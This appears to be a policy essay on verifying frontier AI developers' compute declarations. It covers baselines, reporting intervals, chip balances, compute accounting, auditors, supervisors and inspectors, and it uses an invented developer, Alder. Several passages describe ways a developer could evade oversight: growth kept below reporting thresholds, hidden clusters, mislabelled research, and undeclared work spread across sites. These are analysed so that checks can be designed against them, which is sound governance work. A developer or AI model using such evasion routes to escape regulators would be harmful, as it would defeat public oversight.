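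The safety report is a baseline, and engineers use the term "configuration control" for keeping the plant and its documents in agreement. The eCFR's *Evaluating changes to programs included in licensing-basis information*, part of a newer set of reactor rules, applies the idea to changes in organisations as well as equipment. That would be useful for AI, since a developer can change who controls a training run without changing any chips. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, is revising all its regulations under an executive order of May 2025, so the details may change.

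The plant operator compares each change with the latest edition of the safety report plus any changes made since. This keeps the record accurate, but under an AI rule it would let a developer grow gradually without reporting. Suppose a developer has to report any increase above 5%, and it adds 4% more chips every month. If it compares each month's total with the previous month's, it can grow by 60% in a year without reporting anything. If it compares each total with the last one it reported, it has to report in the second month, when growth reaches 8%. An AI baseline should therefore keep the last reported total as well as the current one.

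Nuclear regulators have also looked for a better test than a fixed list of criteria. For some plants, the NRC accepts an alternative that bases the decision more on risk (Federal Register, 2026). An AI regulator might prefer this in principle, because 1,000 extra chips may matter less than one new vendor with access to an unreleased model. But AI developers have no way to estimate the probability of accidents as reliably as nuclear engineers can for many plant accidents.

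### Written boundaries in security certification

FedRAMP, the US programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, also requires a written boundary. Under FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026), a cloud company draws its own boundary using the government's test, which requires it to include everything likely to handle federal customer data or affect that data's security. For any outside service that meets this test, the company explains how and why it uses the service and what it does to limit the risk.

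FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sorts changes into three kinds:

| Kind of change | Example | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | Ordinary software patches | None |
| Adaptive | Swapping one managed database for a similar one | Within 10 business days after finishing |
| Transformative | Replacing the cloud company that a service runs on | 30 and 10 business days before starting, then 5 after finishing |

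FedRAMP treats adding capacity to meet demand as a routine change. This makes sense for protecting customer data, since another thousand servers with the same settings don't change how the service works. But an AI regulator that copied this classification would not be notified when a developer doubled its compute.

A SOC 2 report, in which an outside accountant examines a company's security controls, also contains a written description of the system. The company can leave its cloud supplier's controls out of the examination and refer customers to the supplier's own report. This can be reasonable for a customer checking whether its data is safe, but an AI developer that rents nearly all its chips could get a good report that covers few of the machines it uses. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) note in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that AI developers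 already publish SOC 2 and similar certificates, but they find little evidence that outside assurance extends to how the whole company is run.

### A model baseline

The table sets out a baseline for an invented developer called Alder, as of 1 January 2027.

| Field | What to record | Alder's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Entities | Each company, its owners and who controls it | Alder and its British subsidiary |
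| Sites | Address, owner, operator and security standard | Alder's own building in Ohio; a cloud company's site in Texas |
| Chips | Type, serial numbers, H100-equivalents and user | 10,000 H100s in Ohio; 40,000 in Texas |
| Compute contracts | Supplier, capacity, dates and right to exclusive use | One for the Texas site, until 2030 |
| Vendors | Service, access to models or plans, and subcontractors that share the access | An annotation firm, an outside tester and a firm that generates training text |
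| Data sources | Supplier, origin and stage of training | Web pages, licensed books, graded answers and generated text |
| Exclusions | Anything nearby that Alder left out, and why | 600 old GPUs that only edit marketing videos; a 10% stake in a robotics company whose chips Alder cannot use |

Each entry also needs a date, a piece of evidence and the name of someone who will answer questions about it. The vendor field could be a supplier register like the ones banks keep. Workload logs would stay in a separate database, because they change every minute while the baseline changes weekly or monthly.

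Chips and contracts need separate fields because a developer may sign a contract years before the chips arrive. Each exclusion needs a reason specific enough to check. "Not relevant to AI" is too vague to verify, but an inspector could check whether the 600 old GPUs are connected to Alder's training network.

### Three changes at Alder

In March, Alder signs a contract with a second cloud company for 20,000 H100s in Norway, to start in July. This will raise its total by 40%, from 50,000 to 70,000, far above a 5% threshold. Alder should report the contract within 10 business days of signing it, and the chips within 10 business days of gaining access to them. If only the second report were compulsory, the regulator would lose about four months in which to ask about security in Norway.

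In May, Alder agrees to buy the firm that generates its training text, which has 80 employees and 1,200 H100s. The chips are about 2% of Alder's total, so they would not trigger a report by themselves. But the purchase changes which companies are inside the boundary and brings in the firm's own suppliers. If the firm also sells data to Alder's rivals, Alder could exclude the rivals' confidential files and give confidentiality as the reason. Alder should notify the regulator privately 30 business days before completing the purchase. It should have 30 business days after completion to fill in the details, because a buyer often doesn't know all of a company's suppliers until it owns the company.

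In August, Alder moves a half-finished training run from Texas to Norway. The number of chips stays the same, so a hardware inventory would show no change. But the model's weights are going to a new operator in another country, and Alder should report this 10 business days before they leave. Alder could record later moves between the two sites in its workload logs, as long as the security at both sites stays the same. If every move required a notice, a company that shifts jobs every day would have to send one every day. If a fire in Texas forced Alder to move the run at once, it could report the move afterwards, as FedRAMP allows in an emergency.

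Two other changes would deserve 10 business days' advance notice: giving a new vendor access to an unreleased model, and moving anything from inside the boundary to the list of exclusions. Small amounts of on-demand compute, new licensed books and ordinary replacements of broken chips could wait for a quarterly update.

At the end of September, Alder can calculate its own material balance. It started the year with 50,000 chips, gained 20,000 in Norway and 1,200 with the data firm, and returned 3,000 to the Texas cloud company, so it should have 68,200. If a count comes to 67,900, Alder has to account for the other 300, which might be away for repair or running somewhere Alder hasn't declared.

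### Reporting intervals

Existing rules and proposals use very different intervals. The table includes the fortnightly disclosure that Dean and Larsen suggest for shares of compute.

| Rule or proposal | Regular update | When something changes |
|---|---|---|
| New York disclosure statement | Every two years | Renewal on a material change, with no stated number of days |
| Safety reports for US power reactors | At least every two years | Licence amendment before some changes |
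| IAEA safeguards | Yearly under the Additional Protocol | Within 30 days after the month of an inventory change |
| Draft superintelligence agreement | Every 90 days | 14 days before chips move |
| FedRAMP change notices | None | From 30 business days before to 10 after |
| Dean and Larsen's disclosure | About every two weeks | None |

A rule in the Federal Register (2024) requires American research reactors and similar facilities to update their safety reports at least every five years, a longer interval than power reactors are allowed. Countries that report voluntarily to the IAEA may do so quarterly or monthly, according to Krawec.

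Developers that sign the EU's code of practice agree to record material changes in their model documentation and keep the documents for at least ten years after releasing the model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The code sets no fixed interval for updating the documentation. A federal bill would require larger American developers to file registration and disclosure statements, publish quarterly assessments of the catastrophic risks of using their models internally, and have a yearly independent audit, as Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reported in July 2026.

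New York's two-year interval would be much too long for chips, though it may be adequate for office addresses. The law also requires renewal after a material change, which helps, but it doesn't define "material". The penalty for failing to file or to correct false information is $1,000 a day, on top of any other penalties. A year's delay would cost $365,000, which is trivial for a company that spends billions on compute.

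Quarterly updates, with quicker notices for large changes, seem a reasonable minimum for an AI baseline. Safety incidents need a separate, faster procedure. California, for example, shortens its usual 15-day reporting deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk, according to JD Supra.

### Objections

The most practical objection is that the record will always be out of date. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection procedures have largely lasted since 1997 because the weapons have barely changed. They estimate that AI changes every 6 to 24 months and conclude that AI inspection procedures would need continuous revision. Gomez and colleagues cite estimates that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year and that major models come out about every 110 days.

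If a developer's chips quadrupled every year, a two-year-old baseline would list only 6% of them, a one-year-old baseline 25%, and a 90-day-old baseline about 71%. Frequent updates help a good deal, and notices of large contracts would cover many of the chips still missing. Other parts of the baseline change more slowly. Gomez and colleagues expect audits of a company's governance to stay valid much longer than audits of its models, so Alder could review its list of entities once a year, and sooner if it bought or sold a company.

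The thresholds in the baseline would also go out of date. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a rule that covered sites with 10,000 chips would have to cover sites with about 3,300 a year later, and 1,100 the year after, to keep covering the development of equally capable AI. A regulator would need the power to change the thresholds without new legislation.

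Developers might also object that reporting will slow them down, and FedRAMP's experience partly supports them. FedRAMP used to require cloud companies to ask permission for significant changes. Its *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) describes this requirement as one of the largest incentives for companies to build separate versions of their services for the government. An AI developer facing the same requirement might leave its declared systems unchanged and do new work elsewhere. Requiring notification instead of permission avoids most of that problem. FedRAMP can still require a company under a corrective plan to get advance approval, and an AI regulator could do the same with a developer that had filed false reports.

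Trade secrets are a more serious concern. A rival that saw Alder's Norwegian contract could guess when its next large model would be ready. But the nuclear industry files design information even though it has commercial and military secrets of its own. The British questionnaire is marked "highly confidential" and must be signed for whenever it is sent. Alder could publish its total compute and give the details only to the regulator. Gomez and colleagues describe further precautions for auditors, including levels of access, secure rooms and time limits.

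These precautions control documents better than they control what people remember. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that international nuclear and chemical inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million, so a developer could easily hire an inspector who had just read its rival's baseline. A regulator would need to pay its staff more or require them to wait before joining a developer, and probably both.

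A complete baseline would also be valuable to thieves. It would show them where the chips were, which vendors had access and perhaps which vendor was easiest to attack. The Mercor leak reportedly helped outsiders find an unreleased Claude model, though it revealed much less than a baseline would. A regulator holding ten developers' baselines would be a more attractive target than any single developer.

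The best reply is to split the baseline between the regulator and the developer. The regulator could hold the list of companies and the chip totals, while the developer kept serial numbers, network plans and the location of model weights on its own premises for inspectors to read. Each half could refer to sites by code names. Splitting the baseline would slow inspections, and the developer could alter the part it held. To make alterations detectable, the developer could give the regulator a cryptographic hash of each version, a short string of characters calculated from the file. Changing even one serial number would produce a different hash, but a thief who stole the hash could not reconstruct the file from it.

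Finally, a developer that writes its own boundary may draw it to suit itself. Alder might describe a research cluster as a customer-service system, or decide that a sister company falls outside the boundary. But a regulator would struggle to write the first draft, because the developer knows far more about its contracts and systems. California's SB 53 deals with a similar problem by letting companies design their own safety practices while government bodies check their claims. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call this approach "trust but verify" in their Carnegie Endowment report.

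The law could set the test for what belongs in the baseline, as FedRAMP does, and let the developer apply it. A senior executive would sign the result, and the regulator could reject an exclusion and order the developer to add the item. This would work well for disagreements about listed items, such as the 600 old GPUs, but it would not help with a cluster that Alder had left off both the inventory and the list of exclusions.

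## How could an outsider check that nothing was left out?

An inspector can check whether a list of chips is accurate by visiting some of them. Suppose Alder, the invented developer with the documented baseline, lists 68,000 chips, and the inspector picks 100 at random. If 3% of the listed chips were not where Alder said they were, the inspector would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. But these visits don't test completeness, meaning that a declaration leaves out nothing that belongs in it. Even an inspector who visited all 68,000 chips would never come across a cluster that Alder had left off the list.

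To test completeness, the inspector has to start from records that Alder did not write, such as chip makers' sales records. If 1% of the chips sold to Alder were missing from its declaration, a random sample of 300 chips from the sales records would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

### Three places to look

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, breaks the work of checking a developer or a country into three main parts:

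- **Declared uses:** whether the developer really did the work it declared, and whether that work followed the rules.
- **Undeclared uses of known data centres:** whether declared chips also did work that the developer did not report.
- **Hidden data centres:** whether the developer has chips that it did not declare, at a separate site, in part of a known site, or spread over many small ones.

Lifland makes nearly the same division for audits of how a developer uses its compute. Auditors have to confirm that the compute they can see follows the claimed split, and then confirm that there is no other compute. Lifland adds that a developer could do research with another company's publicly available models. That work would run on the other company's chips, so the developer's chip records would not show it.

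A developer that wanted to cheat would cheat where inspectors were least likely to notice. Suppose inspectors would detect a false job record 95% of the time, an unreported job 80% of the time and a hidden site 30% of the time. The chance of catching a determined cheat would then be about 30%, and better checks on job records would hardly change it.

A developer could also cheat a little in several places. If inspectors looked only for more than 10,000 undeclared chips in each place, a developer could use 9,000 chips for unreported work at known sites and keep another 9,000 at hidden ones. Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limit for each place at half the overall limit.

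They consider only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. For example, 5,000 H100s running for 90 days at 40% of peak speed would perform about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly a seventh of the 10^26 threshold in the US state laws. Smaller projects could escape notice, but inspectors would not have to intrude on universities and hobbyists.

### Chips sold and chips declared

An outsider could also use the sales records to calculate a chip balance, much as nuclear inspectors calculate a material balance. Suppose a larger developer, Birch, owns some chips and rents others from two cloud companies. The table counts them in H100-equivalents.

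| Item | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Sold to Birch | 100,000 |
| Sold to the first cloud company | 700,000 |
| Sold to the second cloud company | 450,000 |
| **Total sold** | **1,250,000** |
| Declared as Birch's compute | 600,000 |
| Declared as used by the cloud companies or their other customers | 540,000 |
| Retired, with evidence | 40,000 |
| In transit | 30,000 |
| **Remainder to explain** | **40,000** |

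The balance has to include the cloud companies' other customers. Otherwise a cloud company could attribute any missing chips to customers it did not name.

The remaining 40,000 H100s are about 3% of the chips sold. At 40% of peak speed, they would reach 10^26 FLOP in about ten weeks, so the regulator should ask about them. The explanation may be innocent. Perhaps 22,000 chips failed and the manufacturer replaced them, but nobody recorded the failed ones as retired. Another 10,000 might be in a warehouse, waiting to be installed. That would leave 8,000 chips, which would need a year to reach the threshold.

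If Birch could not explain the last 8,000, the regulator would have options between ignoring them and accusing Birch of cheating. Baker and colleagues list several steps for ambiguous cases, starting with a request for clarification and a focused investigation. Later steps include more intrusive checks, a temporary pause of some clusters and partial penalties.

The balance covers only three companies, so it would miss any chips that an affiliate, a vendor or a third cloud company bought for Birch's use. A regulator would therefore do better to start from everything the chip makers sold and account for every large buyer. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes this for an agreement between the United States and China. Governments would compare declared compute with production and sales records that the leading chip producers would have to hand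 over, with satellite images and electricity use as a further check.

The monthly shipment reports under the November 2026 export rule will supply some of these records. Chips sold years ago are harder to trace because they may have changed hands several times. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors follow a random sample of chips from factory to destruction. They think inspectors could also locate many existing chips. Remote location checks could help with newer chips.

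### How large an error is acceptable

Every count will have some error, and how much an error matters depends on the size of the total. The table shows how long the missing chips would take to reach 10^26 FLOP at 40% of peak speed. The last row uses the Institute for Progress's estimate of the compute available to China in 2026.

| Total, in H100-equivalents | 1% missing | 3% missing | 6% missing |
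|---|---|---|---|
| 68,000 (Alder) | 12 years | 4 years | 2 years |
| 1 million | 290 days | 98 days | 49 days |
| 4.6 million (China) | 64 days | 21 days | 11 days |

An error of 3% is harmless at Alder, but in a country with millions of chips the same error could hide a large training run every three weeks. A regulator should therefore set its tolerance in chips or FLOP, not as a percentage. If it allowed every developer to leave 2,000 chips unexplained, Alder could meet the limit with a 3% error, while a developer with a million chips would have to account for 99.8% of them.

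### Work inside a known data centre

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to find out whether the declared jobs explain everything the chips did. Baker and colleagues' approach, which they call compute accounting, is to try to match all large-scale use of AI chips to declared, permitted work. Accounting for electricity instead would be more intrusive, since electricity has many other uses. Data and algorithms take up so little physical space that inspectors could easily miss them.

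Under one version of compute accounting, the developer declares each job and supplies its code, data and results. Inspectors rerun random parts of the job on chips they control to see whether they get about the same results. They then estimate how much computing the declared jobs needed and compare that estimate with readings from sensors in the data centre. Unreported work could make the declared jobs look too slow, raise power use above what those jobs needed, or produce an unexpected pattern in the readings.

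Suppose Birch declares that one training run used 30,000 H100s for 20 days, or 14.4 million GPU-hours. The inspectors calculate that the run averaged 30% of the chips' peak speed, although good engineers should have reached 40%. At 40%, the run would have needed only 10.8 million GPU-hours. The other 3.6 million would be enough for about 5 × 10^24 FLOP of unreported work, or a twentieth of 10^26, but Birch's engineers may just have written slow software.

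Because of these uncertainties, Baker and colleagues think measurements from outside the chips are best suited to rules that can tolerate a small fraction of compute going undeclared. That fraction becomes more dangerous as training becomes more efficient.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent sets of methods, which they call layers. Each could in principle cover declared uses, undeclared uses and hidden data centres.

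| Layer | How it could reveal a false or incomplete declaration | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep signed records of the work they do | Researchers have repeatedly broken such features |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Meters record power use and other physical signs of activity | Readings are imprecise |
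| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Staff give inconsistent answers | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather evidence with or without cooperation | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

The layers that rely on chips could be expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s with more secure chips, at $30,000 each, would cost $120 billion. Network taps and sensors can be added to existing data centres, but precise measurements might require one device per chip. All parties would also have to trust that nobody had built the devices to spy.

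Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work need much less preparation. They rely on secrets being hard to keep when many people know them. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google credited 1,254 to Gemini. A developer could give secret work to a small, carefully chosen group, and may need fewer people as AI agents do more of the research, but it would still need people to build and maintain the data centre.

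Each layer also makes the others harder to evade. For example, someone who wanted to defeat the sensors would probably need help from technicians, any of whom might tell an inspector.

Experts disagree about how much of this is ready. The United Nations policy brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says it is possible to verify the amount and allocation of compute now or in the near future. Baker and colleagues are more cautious about allocation, because they expect that determined governments could get around the chip-based methods and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. The United Nations brief may well be right about a cooperative company, but a treaty between rivals has to work when one of them is trying to cheat. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argues that investing in verification now could make future agreements cheaper and reduce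 the security concerns about them.

### Auditors

Independent auditors could check a developer's declaration much as accountants check its finances. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which show how much confidence an audit deserves:

- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company provides and mostly assess particular systems. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level for frontier AI in general.
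- **AAL-2** gives auditors more private information, makes them less dependent on the company's statements and covers risks across the company. It is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- **AAL-3** takes still less on trust, but is not yet feasible.
- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out any deception large enough to matter. It is not yet feasible either.

An AAL-1 audit could find mistakes in Birch's list of chips but would be unlikely to find a cluster that Birch had concealed. AAL-2 auditors would have a better chance, particularly if they could read contracts and interview staff. A regulator that needs proof that nothing is missing needs something close to AAL-4, so it should not treat a good AAL-1 report as that proof.

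Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods and widen the scope when they find something unexpected. They also want conclusions to lapse when the facts behind them change. For example, a finding that Birch's chip list was complete in March should lapse if Birch signs a large new cloud contract in April.

Even an audit of the whole company may not cover a cloud company or an affiliate. Unless the law provides otherwise, the auditor needs permission from those companies or a contract that requires them to cooperate.

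Financial auditors face a similar problem when a company has an interest in a data centre through a separate venture. *What Makes a Critical Audit Matter Useful to Investors?* (Usvyatsky, 2026) discusses a venture behind Meta's AI data centre in Louisiana. Meta had to decide whether the venture belonged in its accounts, which depended on who had the power to direct the activities that most affected the venture's financial results. Investors could not check Meta's answer because the agreements were private, but Meta's auditor, EY, had read them.

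EY drew attention to the judgement but did not explain in its description what roles Meta and its financial partners played in decisions, or how those roles might change. An auditor could make a similar judgement about which affiliates and leased sites belong to an AI developer. The auditor should give the facts behind that judgement to at least the regulator, because a change in the companies' roles could move an entire data centre into or out of the boundary.

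### The 6% estimate

In the basic method of Dean and Larsen's disclosure scheme, the company logs and classifies its own jobs. They don't think this method is strong enough to verify a slowdown, when companies would have more reason to cheat.

Dean and Larsen argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under that pressure. The estimate assumes that companies accept these measures and that Dean and Larsen have anticipated the important ways to cheat. They identify seven kinds of attack on the figures. The two that worry them most, outside compute and mislabelled research, can happen without anyone lying. No trial supports the 6% figure yet, so it is better to treat it as a target.

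An error of 6% would also be large enough to matter. If a company declared that 20% of its compute went to research, and another 6% was research under a different label, the true share would be 26%, which is 30% more than declared. Dean and Larsen propose that each report list any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, so that readers could see whether the doubtful part was a few old machines or a whole cluster.

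### Supervisors on the bank model

Bank supervisors watch a company continuously instead of visiting once a year. Large American banks send their supervisors daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports. The supervisors can also demand documents, attend internal meetings and question staff. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies.

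Supervision helps with completeness mainly because the supervisor decides what to ask for. A developer that knows an auditor will ask for the same five reports every year can prepare them carefully and keep problems out of them. But a supervisor who notices an odd payment to a data firm can ask what it was for, then ask to see the contract.

Teams of this size would be affordable for AI supervision. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that the United States has five to ten frontier companies, so the supervisor would need roughly 75 to 200 people. But it could reach affiliates, cloud providers and vendors only if the law gave it that power, as EU law does for some technology companies that serve banks.

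### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two developers have given outsiders access before any law required it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 that independent evaluators should work inside frontier companies with access like an employee's, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. This was the first of three steps in a plan to slow the development of more capable models.

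On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff this kind of access. It compared them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

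These assessors may notice things that a visiting auditor would miss, such as an undeclared project that everyone in the office talks about. They have less independent power than bank examiners because their access comes from an agreement with the company. Employee-level access would not normally extend to a cloud company's own logs or a vendor's machines, but the assessors could still compare the developer's cloud bills with its chip list.

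| Who checks | Who sets the scope | Reach beyond the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors | The developer and auditor agree it; the auditor should be able to widen it | Affiliates, clouds and vendors that agree to cooperate |
| Continuous supervisors | The supervisor, within its legal powers | Any company the law covers |
| Whole-lab inspectors | Governments, by agreement | Any company or site the agreement covers |
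| Embedded assessors | The developer and assessor agree it | Mostly the developer's own records of other companies |

### Are human inspectors enough?

AI Frontiers proposes whole-lab inspection as a way to verify a slowdown without new technology. The United States and China would each send inspectors to work inside the other's AI companies. The inspectors would have broad physical access and could read, but not change, company messages, work logs, code and data on chip use. They could also question staff and use AI to search the records.

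AI Frontiers argues that inspection would be enough because AI companies already keep most of the necessary records. They log experiments and computing jobs, and most of them record employees' screens and keystrokes, so it would be very hard to do a large training run without leaving traces or attracting attention. AI Frontiers expects that inspection could support many years of delay while engineers developed better tools. It also notes that American and Russian inspectors counted nuclear warheads by hand for more than two decades.

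The argument is persuasive for a large run inside a laboratory full of inspectors. It is less persuasive for finer limits, because deciding whether a computing job is research takes more judgement than counting warheads. Inspectors also can't check a site they don't know about, so AI Frontiers still depends on chip makers' records to find hidden projects.

In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, is less optimistic about keeping data centres open. David expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably require them to shut down, with inspectors and satellites confirming that they had. They could reopen later, once better technical tools were available. Confirming that a building is switched off is much easier than confirming that 100,000 running chips are only serving customers.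 The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether a company could falsify its records without too many people finding out.

An obvious objection to whole-lab inspection is that inspectors from a rival country would be reading some of the most valuable research in the world. AI Frontiers replies that this would change little, since staff already move between companies and governments can steal much of what they want. But that would not reassure a company that had spent heavily on protecting its secrets. Some of the technical methods that Baker and colleagues describe could limit what inspectors learn to little more than a pass or fail result, but the strongest of these are not ready. The objection is weaker within one country, where a regulator can punish its own inspectors for leaking.

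Classified sites are harder to check. Governments may run AI projects where no foreign inspector can enter, and security agencies will not readily give up an advantage. A chip balance could show that 50,000 chips went to such a site, but not what they were used for. AI Frontiers suggests that other countries could respond to a refused inspection by imposing export controls or disrupting the supply of chips. That might deter a refusal, but it could also start the kind of conflict the agreement was supposed to prevent.

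Inspectors may also become too sympathetic to the company they inspect. Someone who spends years in the same office can come to share its staff's outlook, or hope for a job there. Moving inspectors between companies reduces this risk but wastes their knowledge of how each company works. For auditors, Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry in either direction.

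These precautions would be especially useful for supervisors and embedded assessors, who work closely with one company. Inspectors from a rival government are less likely to become too friendly with a developer, but the developer has more reason to worry that they are spies.
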